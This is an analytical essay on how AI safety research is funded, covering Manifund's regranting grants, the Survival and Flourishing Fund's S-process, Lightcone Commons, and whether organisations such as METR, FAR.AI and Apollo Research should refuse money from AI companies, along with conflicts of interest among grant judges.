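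In the self-funded version of 2026, donors choose their own grants and Manifund arranges fiscal sponsorship, grant agreements and bank transfers. It also encourages donors to invest or lend when the recipient is a company. It cites Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, who arranged a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp and a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch. Any proceeds normally go back into the regrantor's account.

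This version is convenient, but it removes the separation between donor and judge. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it now wants such people to fund part of their own budgets.

### Where the regrantors' money went

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant the programme has made. By early July 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, accounted for 146 of those grants and $2.0 million. About half of the 146 were for $5,000 or less. One gave a researcher $600 towards presenting a poster at a conference in Tokyo. A large foundation could hardly process a grant that small for less than $600.

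Most of the money went to a few much larger recipients.

| Project | What it does | Total | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | New AI safety research group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Online forums and an events venue | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | Training and research programme | $115,000 | 4 |
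| Feature film | A cautionary tale about humans gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest | Interactive explainers and demonstrations | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research | How AI systems should treat agents they can't communicate with | $80,000 | 3 |
| Asterisk fellowship | Support for people who blog about AI | $70,000 | 2 |

These eight projects received $1.1 million, more than half of the cycle's total. Lyptus fits the theory best, since one regrantor, Becker, believed in a young group and paid for all of it. Lightcone Infrastructure fits it badly, because it needs about $3 million a year, according to Zvi, and large funders have long known about it. The regrantor Lauren Mangla defended her $50,000 grant by saying that Lightcone finds it harder than most to get money from the usual funders, which Manifund accepts as a good reason. The grant is therefore better evidence that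 individuals will fund projects institutions avoid than that they find projects institutions have missed.

Only part of the $2.0 million went to alignment research. Donors who delegate to individuals also fund those individuals' other interests, which in this cycle included the film, the blogging fellowship and a musical about AI safety. Someone who wants to fund only technical work would have to choose regrantors who do the same.

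Effort was also unevenly spread. Ryan Kidd, Austin Chen and Neel Nanda made 90 of the 146 grants between them, and Nanda and Becker directed about $800,000, or two fifths of the total. The cycle's list includes fourteen people, two of whom gave $100 each. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 aren't on it. There may be a good explanation in each case, such as a change of job, but having many separate judges helps less if four or five people make most of the decisions.

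### What Timaeus can and can't prove

Manifund's best-known success began in August 2023, when one regrantor, Evan Hubinger, chose to fund the first proposal from Timaeus. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money because he had endorsed it, and with a contribution from Marcus Abramovitch the total came to $143,000. Manifund thinks the regrantors' public comments also helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After the merger with Resolution, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

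Manifund values the first grant as if it were an early investor's shares. It estimates that the $143,000 has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had given out. A failed grant normally loses only what it cost, so if that one grant really was worth $7.6 million, the programme has paid for itself even if every other grant achieved nothing.

The weak point is the $7.6 million estimate. A grant doesn't buy shares, and the estimate measures success by how much later funders paid, which is a poor substitute for looking at the research. Oddly, the argument's best evidence that individuals see what institutions miss is the judgment of the field's most influential institution. Timaeus might also have found its first money elsewhere. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have backed it six months later anyway, the regrantors only gave it an earlier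 start. That can matter a great deal to a new group, but it's hard to believe it was worth 53 times the grant.

Even with a correct valuation, a new donor wouldn't know what to expect from the next $5 million. If one early project in a hundred does spectacularly well whoever funds it, a programme that makes 331 grants will have about three such successes by luck.

Manifund's other examples don't settle the matter, because Manifund chose them after seeing how they turned out, with the help of a ranking by Anthropic's model Claude. They are still impressive. Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, from regrantors in 2023 and later built tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to study the inner workings of models. A $190,000 grant helped create a 3,600-question test of hazardous knowledge that has become standard among researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models. Apollo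 Research received $335,000, though Manifund concedes that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already given it $2 million.

Two programmes could report these same successes and have quite different average returns, if the other 300 grants achieved nothing in one and were all modestly useful in the other. To tell the two apart, an assessor would have to follow up every grant from a given year, using a definition of success fixed beforehand, and then compare the results with projects the regrantors turned down. Manifund's public list makes the first step possible.

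Funders can also help by publishing their failures. Balsa Research, a shipping-policy group that Zvi founded, said in a fundraising letter that Zvi (2026) reproduced in December that it had spent about $60,000 on two teams of academics and neither had yet produced meaningful results. If a regranting programme reported on its 2023 grants in this way, donors would learn much more about how its average grant turns out than they could from another success story.

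### How the S-process combines several judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on individual judges, whom it calls recommenders, but it uses an algorithm, the S-process, to combine their choices. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders, while the other three stayed anonymous. All twelve advised a single funder, Tallinn.

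For each applicant, a recommender states how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. That value usually falls as funding rises, because the first $50,000 might pay for a project's only researcher and the tenth $50,000 for a nicer office. The recommenders then take turns giving money to whichever applicant would do the most good with the next dollar by their own figures, as Zvi explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they see a simulation of the result before it is final, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their figures.

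In an invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $100,000 to give out in steps of $50,000. The applicants are a laboratory, a lone theorist and a summer school. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar at each step.

| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first $50,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Laboratory, second $50,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Theorist, first $50,000 | 4 | 9 |
| Theorist, second $50,000 | 1 | 5 |
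| Summer school, first $50,000 | 7 | 2 |
| Summer school, second $50,000 | 5 | 1 |

Ana goes first and funds the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben funds the theorist, whom he values at 9. On her second turn, Ana picks the summer school because she values its first $50,000 at 7 and the laboratory's second $50,000 at 6. Ben then gives the theorist a second $50,000, his best remaining option, which he values at 5. The theorist ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $50,000 each. The result would have been the same if Ben had gone first.

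A committee that funded only what both of them valued at 5 or more would have approved the laboratory's first $50,000 and nothing else. Under the S-process, the theorist can get funded with Ben's support alone. The view's central claim is that one expert's support can be enough, which is an advantage for unfashionable alignment research.

The funder still has plenty of influence. Suppose the funder trusts Ana more and gives her $150,000 and Ben $50,000. Ben runs out of money after his first turn, while Ana gets a third turn and uses it to give the laboratory a second $50,000. The laboratory gets $100,000 and the theorist only $50,000. The theorist has lost $50,000 even though the funder formed no opinion of the theorist's work. In the actual process, funders set a value curve for each recommender, much as recommenders do for applicants, and in at least one round they could also adjust the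 final amounts.

Recommenders can game the system too. If Ana and Ben both cared most about the laboratory, Ben could pretend to be indifferent to it, leave Ana to fund it and spend all his money on the theorist. Zvi admits this is possible but thinks the other participants would notice, and he credits the fund with excluding people who try it. The process therefore needs recommenders who know and trust one another, which makes it harder to bring in strangers.

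### Opening the process to other donors

Lightcone Commons offers a version of the S-process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. A donor who delegates might follow one evaluator's list for the first $500,000, then divide the rest between that evaluator and a second one. The platform simulates where the money would go under each choice. Until donors lock in their allocations, those who dislike the result can reduce their budget or leave.

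The rule for splitting costs addresses an old problem in philanthropy. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that investors like to be first into a good company, because early money buys a larger share, while donors like to be last. When two donors like the same project and one pays for it, the other has more left for projects nobody else wants to fund. If both wait, a good laboratory can end up with nothing. When they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, neither gains by waiting, provided both are honest about what they want.

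Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026. In July, Lightcone Commons expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by 1 November its forecast was $45 million, according to Manifund's table of funders. It had decided the grants by 14 November. It is too early to judge the projects, but the growth in the forecast suggests that donors like an arrangement that lets them look before they commit.

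A shared database helps individual judges find projects outside their own contacts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai as a public database of AI safety projects that need money, where anyone can contribute an evaluation and donors can coordinate. In July 2026 the site was taking applications for a $1 million round of small grants. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a researcher who applies once can reach several sets of judges.

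### Nine minutes per application

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders for about 30 hours of work per round. In the 2026 round they faced more than 200 applications after a preliminary filter, which left about nine minutes for each, not counting meetings. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* reports that Zvi always put in more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, yet still felt he had far too little time. The rules made him return to every application more than once, usually with little benefit. He concluded that the process "was clearly breaking down", though he still supports it overall. The round's recommendations totalled $63 million.

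A year earlier, he had similarly warned that nobody could seriously investigate all the promising applications and that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. With nine minutes, a judge will tend to look at who the applicants are, who vouches for them and whether their earlier work is familiar. Those are reasonable shortcuts, but they favour people the judge already knows about, and delegating to individual experts was supposed to help everyone else.

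Regrantors have fewer proposals to read but not much more time. At Manifund's suggested minimum of five hours a month, a regrantor would have spent 75 hours over the latest cycle. Someone who made ten grants would have had seven and a half hours for each, and someone who made 38, as Kidd did, about two. *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, an early account of another small-grants programme, quotes an Open Philanthropy employee's rough guess of 13 to 75 hours per grant. Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger, and two hours is ample for a grant that pays for a plane ticket, but it seems short for a large one. One regrantor's published case for giving Forethought $100,000 was two sentences about how much Forethought's work had influenced the regrantor's own. That influence may be better evidence than a week of due diligence, but a reader can't tell from the published case whether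 anyone looked at the budget.

One person running an open competition has the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The programme turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to be comfortable funding them.

Lightcone Commons tries to solve the problem by letting evaluators ignore whatever they don't know about. It expects them to spend 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 on each round. Their 2% fee comes to $40,000 if they direct $2 million. Staff first read every application and rate it from one to five stars, and the evaluators have AI tools to help them. Zvi planned to leave out anything outside his main interests, which should improve his judgements of the rest. The disadvantage is that projects in nobody's field may be overlooked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has,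 at least historically, assigned every application to one recommender for investigation, whereas an odd proposal on Lightcone Commons might get a staff member's star rating and no further attention. When the platform launched, one commenter asked whether these ratings would end up guiding where the money went. They easily could, because a busy evaluator will probably open the five-star applications first.

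Speed is a clearer advantage, though a smaller one than Manifund's figure of under a week suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used a small team, had a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. But that figure is measured from the application, while Manifund's is measured from the regrantor's decision. In those sixteen months the team paid out 327 grants worth $12.2 million, while Manifund's regrantors took about three years to make 331 worth $5.1 million. Small grants evidently don't require individual judges. Regrantors can, however, offer someone money before they ask, which a team that waits for applications can't do.

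### The same people in several seats

Separate judges protect a field only if they would make different mistakes. Six people wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report. One of them, Thomas Larsen, later became a Manifund regrantor, and two others, Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh, were among the first seven evaluators to join Lightcone Commons. Two more of those seven evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi, had been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. A theorist who fails to convince one of these people may be evaluated by the same person at the next funder.

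Evaluators' and applicants' networks overlap partly because few people have much experience of judging such work, and partly by design. Lightcone's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, chose its evaluators partly for having networks that included applicants and their references, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. An evaluator who can phone an applicant's former supervisor learns more in ten minutes than an application form could convey. But applicants whose former supervisors are unknown to the evaluators are at a disadvantage, however good their work. Manifund tries to counter this disadvantage by looking for regrantors in different cities, research areas and rival companies, though many of its 2025 regrantors had earlier received its grants.

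Overlap between the regrantors' networks also limits how many projects they can find. If twenty regrantors each know thirty researchers and no two of them know the same person, the programme can reach 600 people. If they all know the same twenty researchers, and each knows ten more whom no other regrantor knows, it can reach only 220.

Regrantors also influence one another through their public write-ups. Two of the other backers of Timaeus gave because Hubinger had, so the four grants were not independent judgements. In March 2026 four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a project on democratic oversight of AI. They may have decided separately, or one may have decided first and the others followed. Manifund could make their judgements more independent by keeping each regrantor's reasons private until the others had decided. But small projects would then lose the endorsements that help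 them raise the rest of their budget, and other funders would lose information that Manifund rightly regards as a public good.

Fewer people supply the money than make the judgements. In July 2026, tentative pledges for Lightcone Commons' first round totalled about $24 million, including $15 million from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. An evaluator can disregard the two men's opinions on any particular project, but may have little money left to allocate if both stop deferring to that evaluator.

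## The case for refusing money from AI companies

Panels and regrantors change who chooses the projects, but the money still comes from the same donors. Some funders and research groups think this isn't enough, so they refuse AI companies' money or limit how much they take. They argue that people who hope for another grant will avoid offending the donors, however many organisations the money passes through.

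### Why the source might matter more than the route

Suppose an AI company gives £5 million to a fund and promises never to comment on its grants. A researcher who plans to apply could propose either a cheaper way to monitor AI agents or a study of whether the company keeps its published safety promises. Nobody tells her which to choose, but she will need another grant in eighteen months, and everyone knows the fund will need another gift from the company. She proposes the monitoring project, so the fund's panel never considers the study, even if it is impartial.

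An intermediary could even make people more cautious. Out of 100 ideas that might annoy the company, suppose researchers drop ten because they worry about the fund's reaction, and the fund rejects nine of the other ninety because it worries about the company's. Two sets of people have then guessed at the company's wishes, and 81 ideas are left. (The numbers are invented, and a company choosing for itself might reject far more than 19.)

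Outsiders can also check a refusal more easily than a firewall, because they need only an honest list of donors, not the grant agreement and a record of what the donor saw. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) notes that Google used similar reasoning about one of its critics, the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, when it questioned the group's work because Oracle, another technology company, funded it.

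ARM Fund argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that AI companies have reason to speed up AI development for their investors. When they work on safety, they have reason to prefer solutions that also improve their finances, and they may play down a catastrophic risk or overrate their ability to control it. ARM Fund thinks outside researchers may be more comfortable saying that a company is acting irresponsibly.

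ARM Fund also argues that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, and largely neglect alignment theory, adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail) and the inner workings of small models. ARM Fund wrote this when the Frontier Model Forum's fund was new, and the evidence since then is mixed. The Alignment Project, whose pool includes company money, has funded economists and LawZero's unusual design, neither of which looks like a developer's typical safety work.

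Even if ARM Fund is right on every point, its argument shows only that the field needs some money from sources other than AI companies. To conclude that every organisation should refuse AI companies' money, one must also believe that accepting it makes an organisation less willing to criticise the donor, and that no safeguard short of refusal would prevent this.

### What each organisation refuses

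Organisations that limit company money draw the line in different places.

| Organisation | What it refuses | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Payment for its risk assessments, and donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees | Free use of companies' models, and money from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and public bodies |
| FAR.AI | Revenue from for-profit AI developers above 10% of its annual total | Paid consulting for developers below that limit |
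| Apollo Research | Pay that depends on its findings, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Fees at market rates from those same organisations |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Any funding from for-profit organisations | Money from nonprofit funders and individuals |

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a unit of text, so the free tokens are a gift in kind. METR also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to remove.

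METR's rule on employees covers gifts made at their direction, so it should cover a grant that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. It wouldn't obviously cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers later decided to support METR. METR's *Why donate?* recommends that most donors use Every.org, which batches their gifts and passes them on without restrictions. METR presumably has to rely partly on donors to exclude themselves. One of its supporters, the Astralis Foundation, also refuses money from the major AI companies and their staff, so two organisations apply a similar rule to that part of METR's budget.

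FAR.AI is the only one of the four whose published limit expressly covers company money that comes through an intermediary. In *We are committed to transparency*, it counts revenue from "charitable entities acting on behalf of for-profit developers" towards the 10% limit. If FAR.AI's revenue were $20 million, it could take $2 million from developers and such charities combined. The wording leaves some cases unclear, such as whether the Frontier Model Forum's fund acts on the companies' behalf when some of its money comes from philanthropists.

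The limit is part of FAR.AI's consulting policy, which has other safeguards. Leadership must approve each engagement, and FAR.AI promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for developers. It keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publishing a vulnerability until the developer has fixed it, but it won't hold back a finding to protect a company from competitors. But it may also sign non-disclosure agreements and let the client own the work. It concedes that it often can't comment publicly on its tests of unreleased models, though it won't sign anything that would stop it speaking freely about publicly available models.

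Apollo Research believes companies should pay for evaluations. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks for fair market value and says evaluators should model themselves on larger, well-established industries. It also bars employees with a financial interest in an organisation from working on that organisation's evaluation. Its ban on separate grants seems to apply only to the organisation that gives the money. Apollo has won a grant from the Frontier Model Forum's fund, and its published norms don't mention company money that arrives through an association.

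The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) refuses money from for-profit organisations and any other money it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. The ban on for-profit money is easy to apply, but it would allow a grant from a nonprofit attached to an AI company, such as the OpenAI Foundation. IAPS could still refuse that grant, but only if it judged that the money might compromise its independence.

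Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, has a published independence policy and tells potential donors that their support helps it operate as an independent lab. Even so, Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* reports that AI developers have used the lab's systems to align frontier models such as Claude 4.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found in 2016, takes corporate money but tries to keep it from influencing particular projects. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate contributions are always for general support. This stops a company from funding a particular report, but it may also make the whole organisation depend on the gift, because a company that leaves takes away money for salaries and rent. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Access Now, a human rights group, resigned from the partnership,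 complaining that it had found no sign of the partnership changing its member companies' attitudes.

### How common ties to industry are

Two studies have counted how often AI researchers have ties to companies. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, with data up to 2020. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of 14 technology companies. When they also counted student funding and past employment, including internships, the figure rose to 125 of the 148 professors they could classify (84%).

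The authors couldn't classify the direct funding of 118 professors, so the true share could be as low as 29% (if none of the 118 had company money) or as high as 73% (if all of them did). They also don't claim that a past fellowship biases anyone's conclusions, and their count treats a student internship fifteen years ago the same as a large current grant.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg used software to sort authors' affiliations into companies and other institutions. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Only 1,574 papers came entirely from company authors, so about nine in ten of the papers with company authors were collaborations with people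 at other institutions.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat a company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affects the work. Their method doesn't detect grants, so a paper would count as academic even if a company paid for the university team's entire project, as long as it employed none of the team's members. The study therefore shows how closely companies and universities work together, but not how much of the research companies pay for or whether their money changes it.

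### Biased findings

The best evidence that research results vary with funding source comes from medicine and nutrition. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of drug studies by Lundh and colleagues (2017) for the finding that studies with drug company funding tend to favour those companies. They also cite Lesser and colleagues (2007), who found that nutrition articles fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as articles with no industry funding.

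The sevenfold difference doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. A drinks company might fund only studies it expects to favour its products, or only scientists who already believed in a product might apply to its maker for funding. The difference also doesn't measure how many of the favourable conclusions were wrong.

Researchers can also tilt results through choices that look reasonable one at a time. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares how researchers judged the benefits and harms of Meta's platforms. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result as significant if the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if there were none, was below 0.1. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election, which used stricter rules, found a 2.6%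 drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers adjusted for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they didn't count the effect as significant, although it would have met the threshold Meta had used for benefits.

The election study was right to make the adjustment. But readers who see both papers will think the evidence is stronger for benefits than for harms, when part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold.

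### A skewed choice of questions

Companies can shape a field by funding scientists whose views already suit them, even if no individual study is biased. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Suppose ten alignment researchers expect a company's method of monitoring AI systems to keep working as models improve, and ten expect it to fail. A neutral funder pays for eight projects, four from each group. The company then pays for six more, all by researchers who expect the method to work. The field now has ten projects led by optimists and four led by sceptics, although the money changed nobody's opinion.

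According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Those scientists became prominent, partly because of the funding. If the same thing happened in alignment, the researchers a company favours today could be sitting on grant panels in ten years, and their decisions could reflect the company's preferences even at a fund that had never taken its money.

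Companies can also fund good research into the part of a problem that others are responsible for. Coca-Cola has funded extensive work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar. An AI developer could likewise fund excellent studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and none on whether it released a model too early.

Measuring this effect would require comparing the questions researchers asked with the ones they would have asked under different funding, and none of the counts of professors or papers does this. Abdalla and Abdalla believe the effect is real but rely mainly on historical cases and leaked documents. These show that some companies have tried to steer research, but not how often they succeed.

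### Silence

The third effect, silence, is the hardest to study because researchers rarely announce that they have decided not to publish a criticism, or not to begin work that might lead to one.

Donor pressure is clearest when a donor openly retaliates. Imperial Tobacco regularly funded an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the company withheld the money after the faculty's students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Other organisers who hoped for tobacco money could see that they might lose it if people at their institution acted against the industry's interests.

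Most cases are more ambiguous. When Abdalla and Abdalla wrote about the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, it got about a third of its money from industry. They found it largely quiet about ethical issues its funders had caused, but they concede that the funding may not be the reason. Many research institutes with no corporate donors also avoid public arguments.

### Whether anyone has tested money that came through an intermediary

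The choice between refusing the money and separating donors from the selection of projects depends entirely on whether an intermediary reduces these effects. The studies don't settle this, because none of them separates research that a company funded directly from research that it funded through an independent panel. Abdalla and Abdalla count funding directly from companies, Bosten and Kleinberg count affiliations, and the medical and nutrition results, as Bosten and Kleinberg describe them, compare industry-funded work with other work.

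In 1954, cigarette companies set up an intermediary, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and by 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, lawyers usually controlled the funding, and the people responsible refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. The industry used the grants to defend itself, and at a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors received a list of the universities and medical schools it had supported.

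The Council shows that an advisory board of eminent scientists doesn't make a fund independent. Supporters of firewalls can fairly reply that the Council never had one, because the industry's lawyers chose the projects. The Alignment Project differs on this point because its panel works for a government. The Frontier Model Forum's fund is closer to the Council in form, but it has paid for research on dangerous behaviour in AI models, whereas the Council avoided studying its industry's main danger.

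### How far drug trials resemble alignment research

The sponsor of a drug trial usually wants it to show that the drug is safe and effective, so that the company can sell it. In alignment research, it can be hard to say which result favours the donor. A study showing that a company's model deceives users is embarrassing for the company, but its engineers need to know. An alarming finding might help a large developer if it led to rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, which is one of the incentives ARM Fund worries about. A proof about idealised agents may not favour any company.

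Drug trials are also easier to compare than alignment papers. Many teams can test the same drug against the same disease, some with the maker's money and some without. Alignment researchers often invent a new method and test it once, so a reviewer would struggle to match company-funded papers with similar independent ones.

These differences don't necessarily make alignment research safer. Medical researchers must describe a trial in a registry before running it, which makes a bad result harder to hide. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that journals that publish research on technology typically don't require this. The alignment field is also small, so a few donors can affect a large share of it.

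The medical evidence probably applies best to evaluations of a named company's model. Like a drug trial, such an evaluation tests a product in which the company has a financial stake, and the results can be favourable or unfavourable. Basic theory doesn't test a product, so the main danger there is more likely to be that nobody funds the work. This suggests that an evaluator has a stronger reason than a mathematician to refuse company money, even if the company would learn more from the evaluator.

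### What refusal costs

The most obvious objection is that refusal makes the field smaller. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was enough to fund about twelve average-sized projects, and some of those researchers might have found no other funder. Refusal can also make hiring harder, as METR's Elizabeth Barnes notes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. METR needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies to judge those companies' increasingly complicated safety arguments, and it has to compete with the companies for staff without taking their payments for evaluations.

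Well-known organisations can afford to refuse or limit money from AI companies. METR has support from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK government, and FAR.AI secured over $30 million of commitments while limiting developers' money to a tenth of its revenue. But a new group whose only possible donor is an AI company could not exist if it refused that company's money.

Refusing payment can also make donors subsidise the companies. Suppose a developer needs an outside assessment that costs $400,000. If a nonprofit does it for free, its donors have paid $400,000 towards the developer's safety work, and that money can't fund anything else. FAR.AI gives this reason for charging developers market rates where practical. The same reasoning supports Apollo Research's demand for fair payment.

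A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please its client. Apollo's rule against payment that depends on results protects its independence during a contract, but a company that dislikes the report can still hire a different evaluator next year. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a lost client is hard to replace.

A limit may be a reasonable compromise. With a limit of 10%, losing every developer's money would hurt FAR.AI but not force it to close, so its leaders could publish a finding that offended all the developers. Bosten and Kleinberg cite Italian research in which academics' output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit vanished. That gives some support to taking a moderate amount, although the research measured how much academics produced, not how independent they were. These studies don't show that 10% is the right figure.

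### Dependence without money

An evaluator that refuses all payment still needs access to what it evaluates. METR is independent of AI companies' money but still relies on their cooperation. In October 2026, its *Featured Research* listed 22 assessments of AI models and their risks, and METR marked 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three all concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

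An evaluator could use a foundation's money to buy tokens for a model already on sale, instead of accepting free ones, and owe the company nothing. Access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records is harder to replace. A foundation cannot buy it, because the company has to offer it and can decline next time. METR said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal commitment from them to keep providing access.

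Social media research shows what can go wrong. When Meta worked with academics to study the 2020 election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. These measures reduced the amount of such content while the researchers were measuring its effects, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone measures its pollution. Reviewers learned of the measures only after publication.

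A company can also punish researchers by withdrawing data they already have. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A research group that had refused all funding from X could still have lost years of work.

Refusing money still helps, because a company that controls both an evaluator's access and its salaries can apply pressure in two ways, and refusal removes one of them. But refusal is a weaker protection than the argument from source suggests, particularly for evaluators, who have the best reason to refuse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose an "absolute firewall" between companies and academics partly because researchers would lose data they can't get anywhere else.

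### Disclosure, levies and compulsory audits

The easiest remedy is to make researchers declare their ties. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a statement or checkbox when researchers submit papers to the main language-processing conferences, which they say had no such requirement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen authors on a prominent AI policy article, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still didn't name them.

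Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a paper, but it doesn't stop funding from influencing which research people propose. The researcher who proposed the monitor instead of the study of safety promises could declare her funding honestly and still make the same choice. For this reason, Abdalla and Abdalla prefer to end or sharply reduce financial ties between companies and the people who study them.

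Under a compulsory levy, AI companies would still fund the research but could not choose whether to pay. The law would set the rate, so a company could not lower it after a year of findings it disliked. A public authority would collect the money, and a separate body would choose the research. At 0.1% of revenue, companies with combined revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

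Levy money would still come from AI companies, so someone who objected strictly to its source would have to refuse it. Probably few people who make the argument from source would go that far. They worry that a donor can stop giving, which a company couldn't do under a levy. The companies could still lobby for a lower rate or a friendlier allocating body, so researchers would depend on politicians instead. Whether that's an improvement depends on how well the law protects the body that chooses the projects.

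Illinois has made companies pay for outside scrutiny without creating a common fund. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Since each developer commissions its own audit, an auditor who hopes for repeat business has much the same reason to be cautious as a grantee does.

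The law may do more to improve access. AVERI, an organisation that promotes the auditing of AI companies and supported the bill, argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to information the public can't see. A company that must commission an audit will find it harder to deny access to every auditor. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to three people at Google DeepMind, an outside evaluator used test prompts that Google couldn't see. This arrangement would stop a company from preparing its model for the test, but the company would still have to give the evaluator access. Compliance audits check only whether a company meets its obligations, so a theorist with an unfashionable idea would still need a grant.

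## Do the intermediaries' own conflicts of interest undermine the arrangement?

Firewalls, regranting and refusing company money all depend on people who can judge alignment research. Most of those people know the applicants, the donors or both, so they often have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a decision, whether or not it does.

The same conflict of interest does more damage in some arrangements than in others. For a fund that takes company money behind a firewall, the most damaging conflict is a tie between a judge and a donor, because people trust the fund only if the two are separate. In a regranting programme, ties between judges and applicants matter more, because one friendly judge is enough to fund a project. For a funder that refuses company money, the main problem is hidden donors, because it has to know where its donations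 come from.

### Why a small field produces conflicts

In February 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund circulated a draft conflict-of-interest policy, *Request for Feedback*. The fund expected to make many of its grants to people and organisations its managers already had a relationship with. *Request for Feedback* explains that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The draft has rules for housemates, former partners and the partners of partners, and suggests that managers consider declaring a tie to anyone they have been on a week-long silent retreat with.

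Even modest ties add up across a panel. Suppose each of six judges has a tie to one applicant in ten, and the ties are independent of each other. The chance that no judge has a tie to a given applicant is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so nearly half the applications involve at least one conflict. If each judge has a tie to one applicant in five, about three quarters do. (Real judges tend to know the same people, which lowers these figures but means that several judges may have to step aside at once.)

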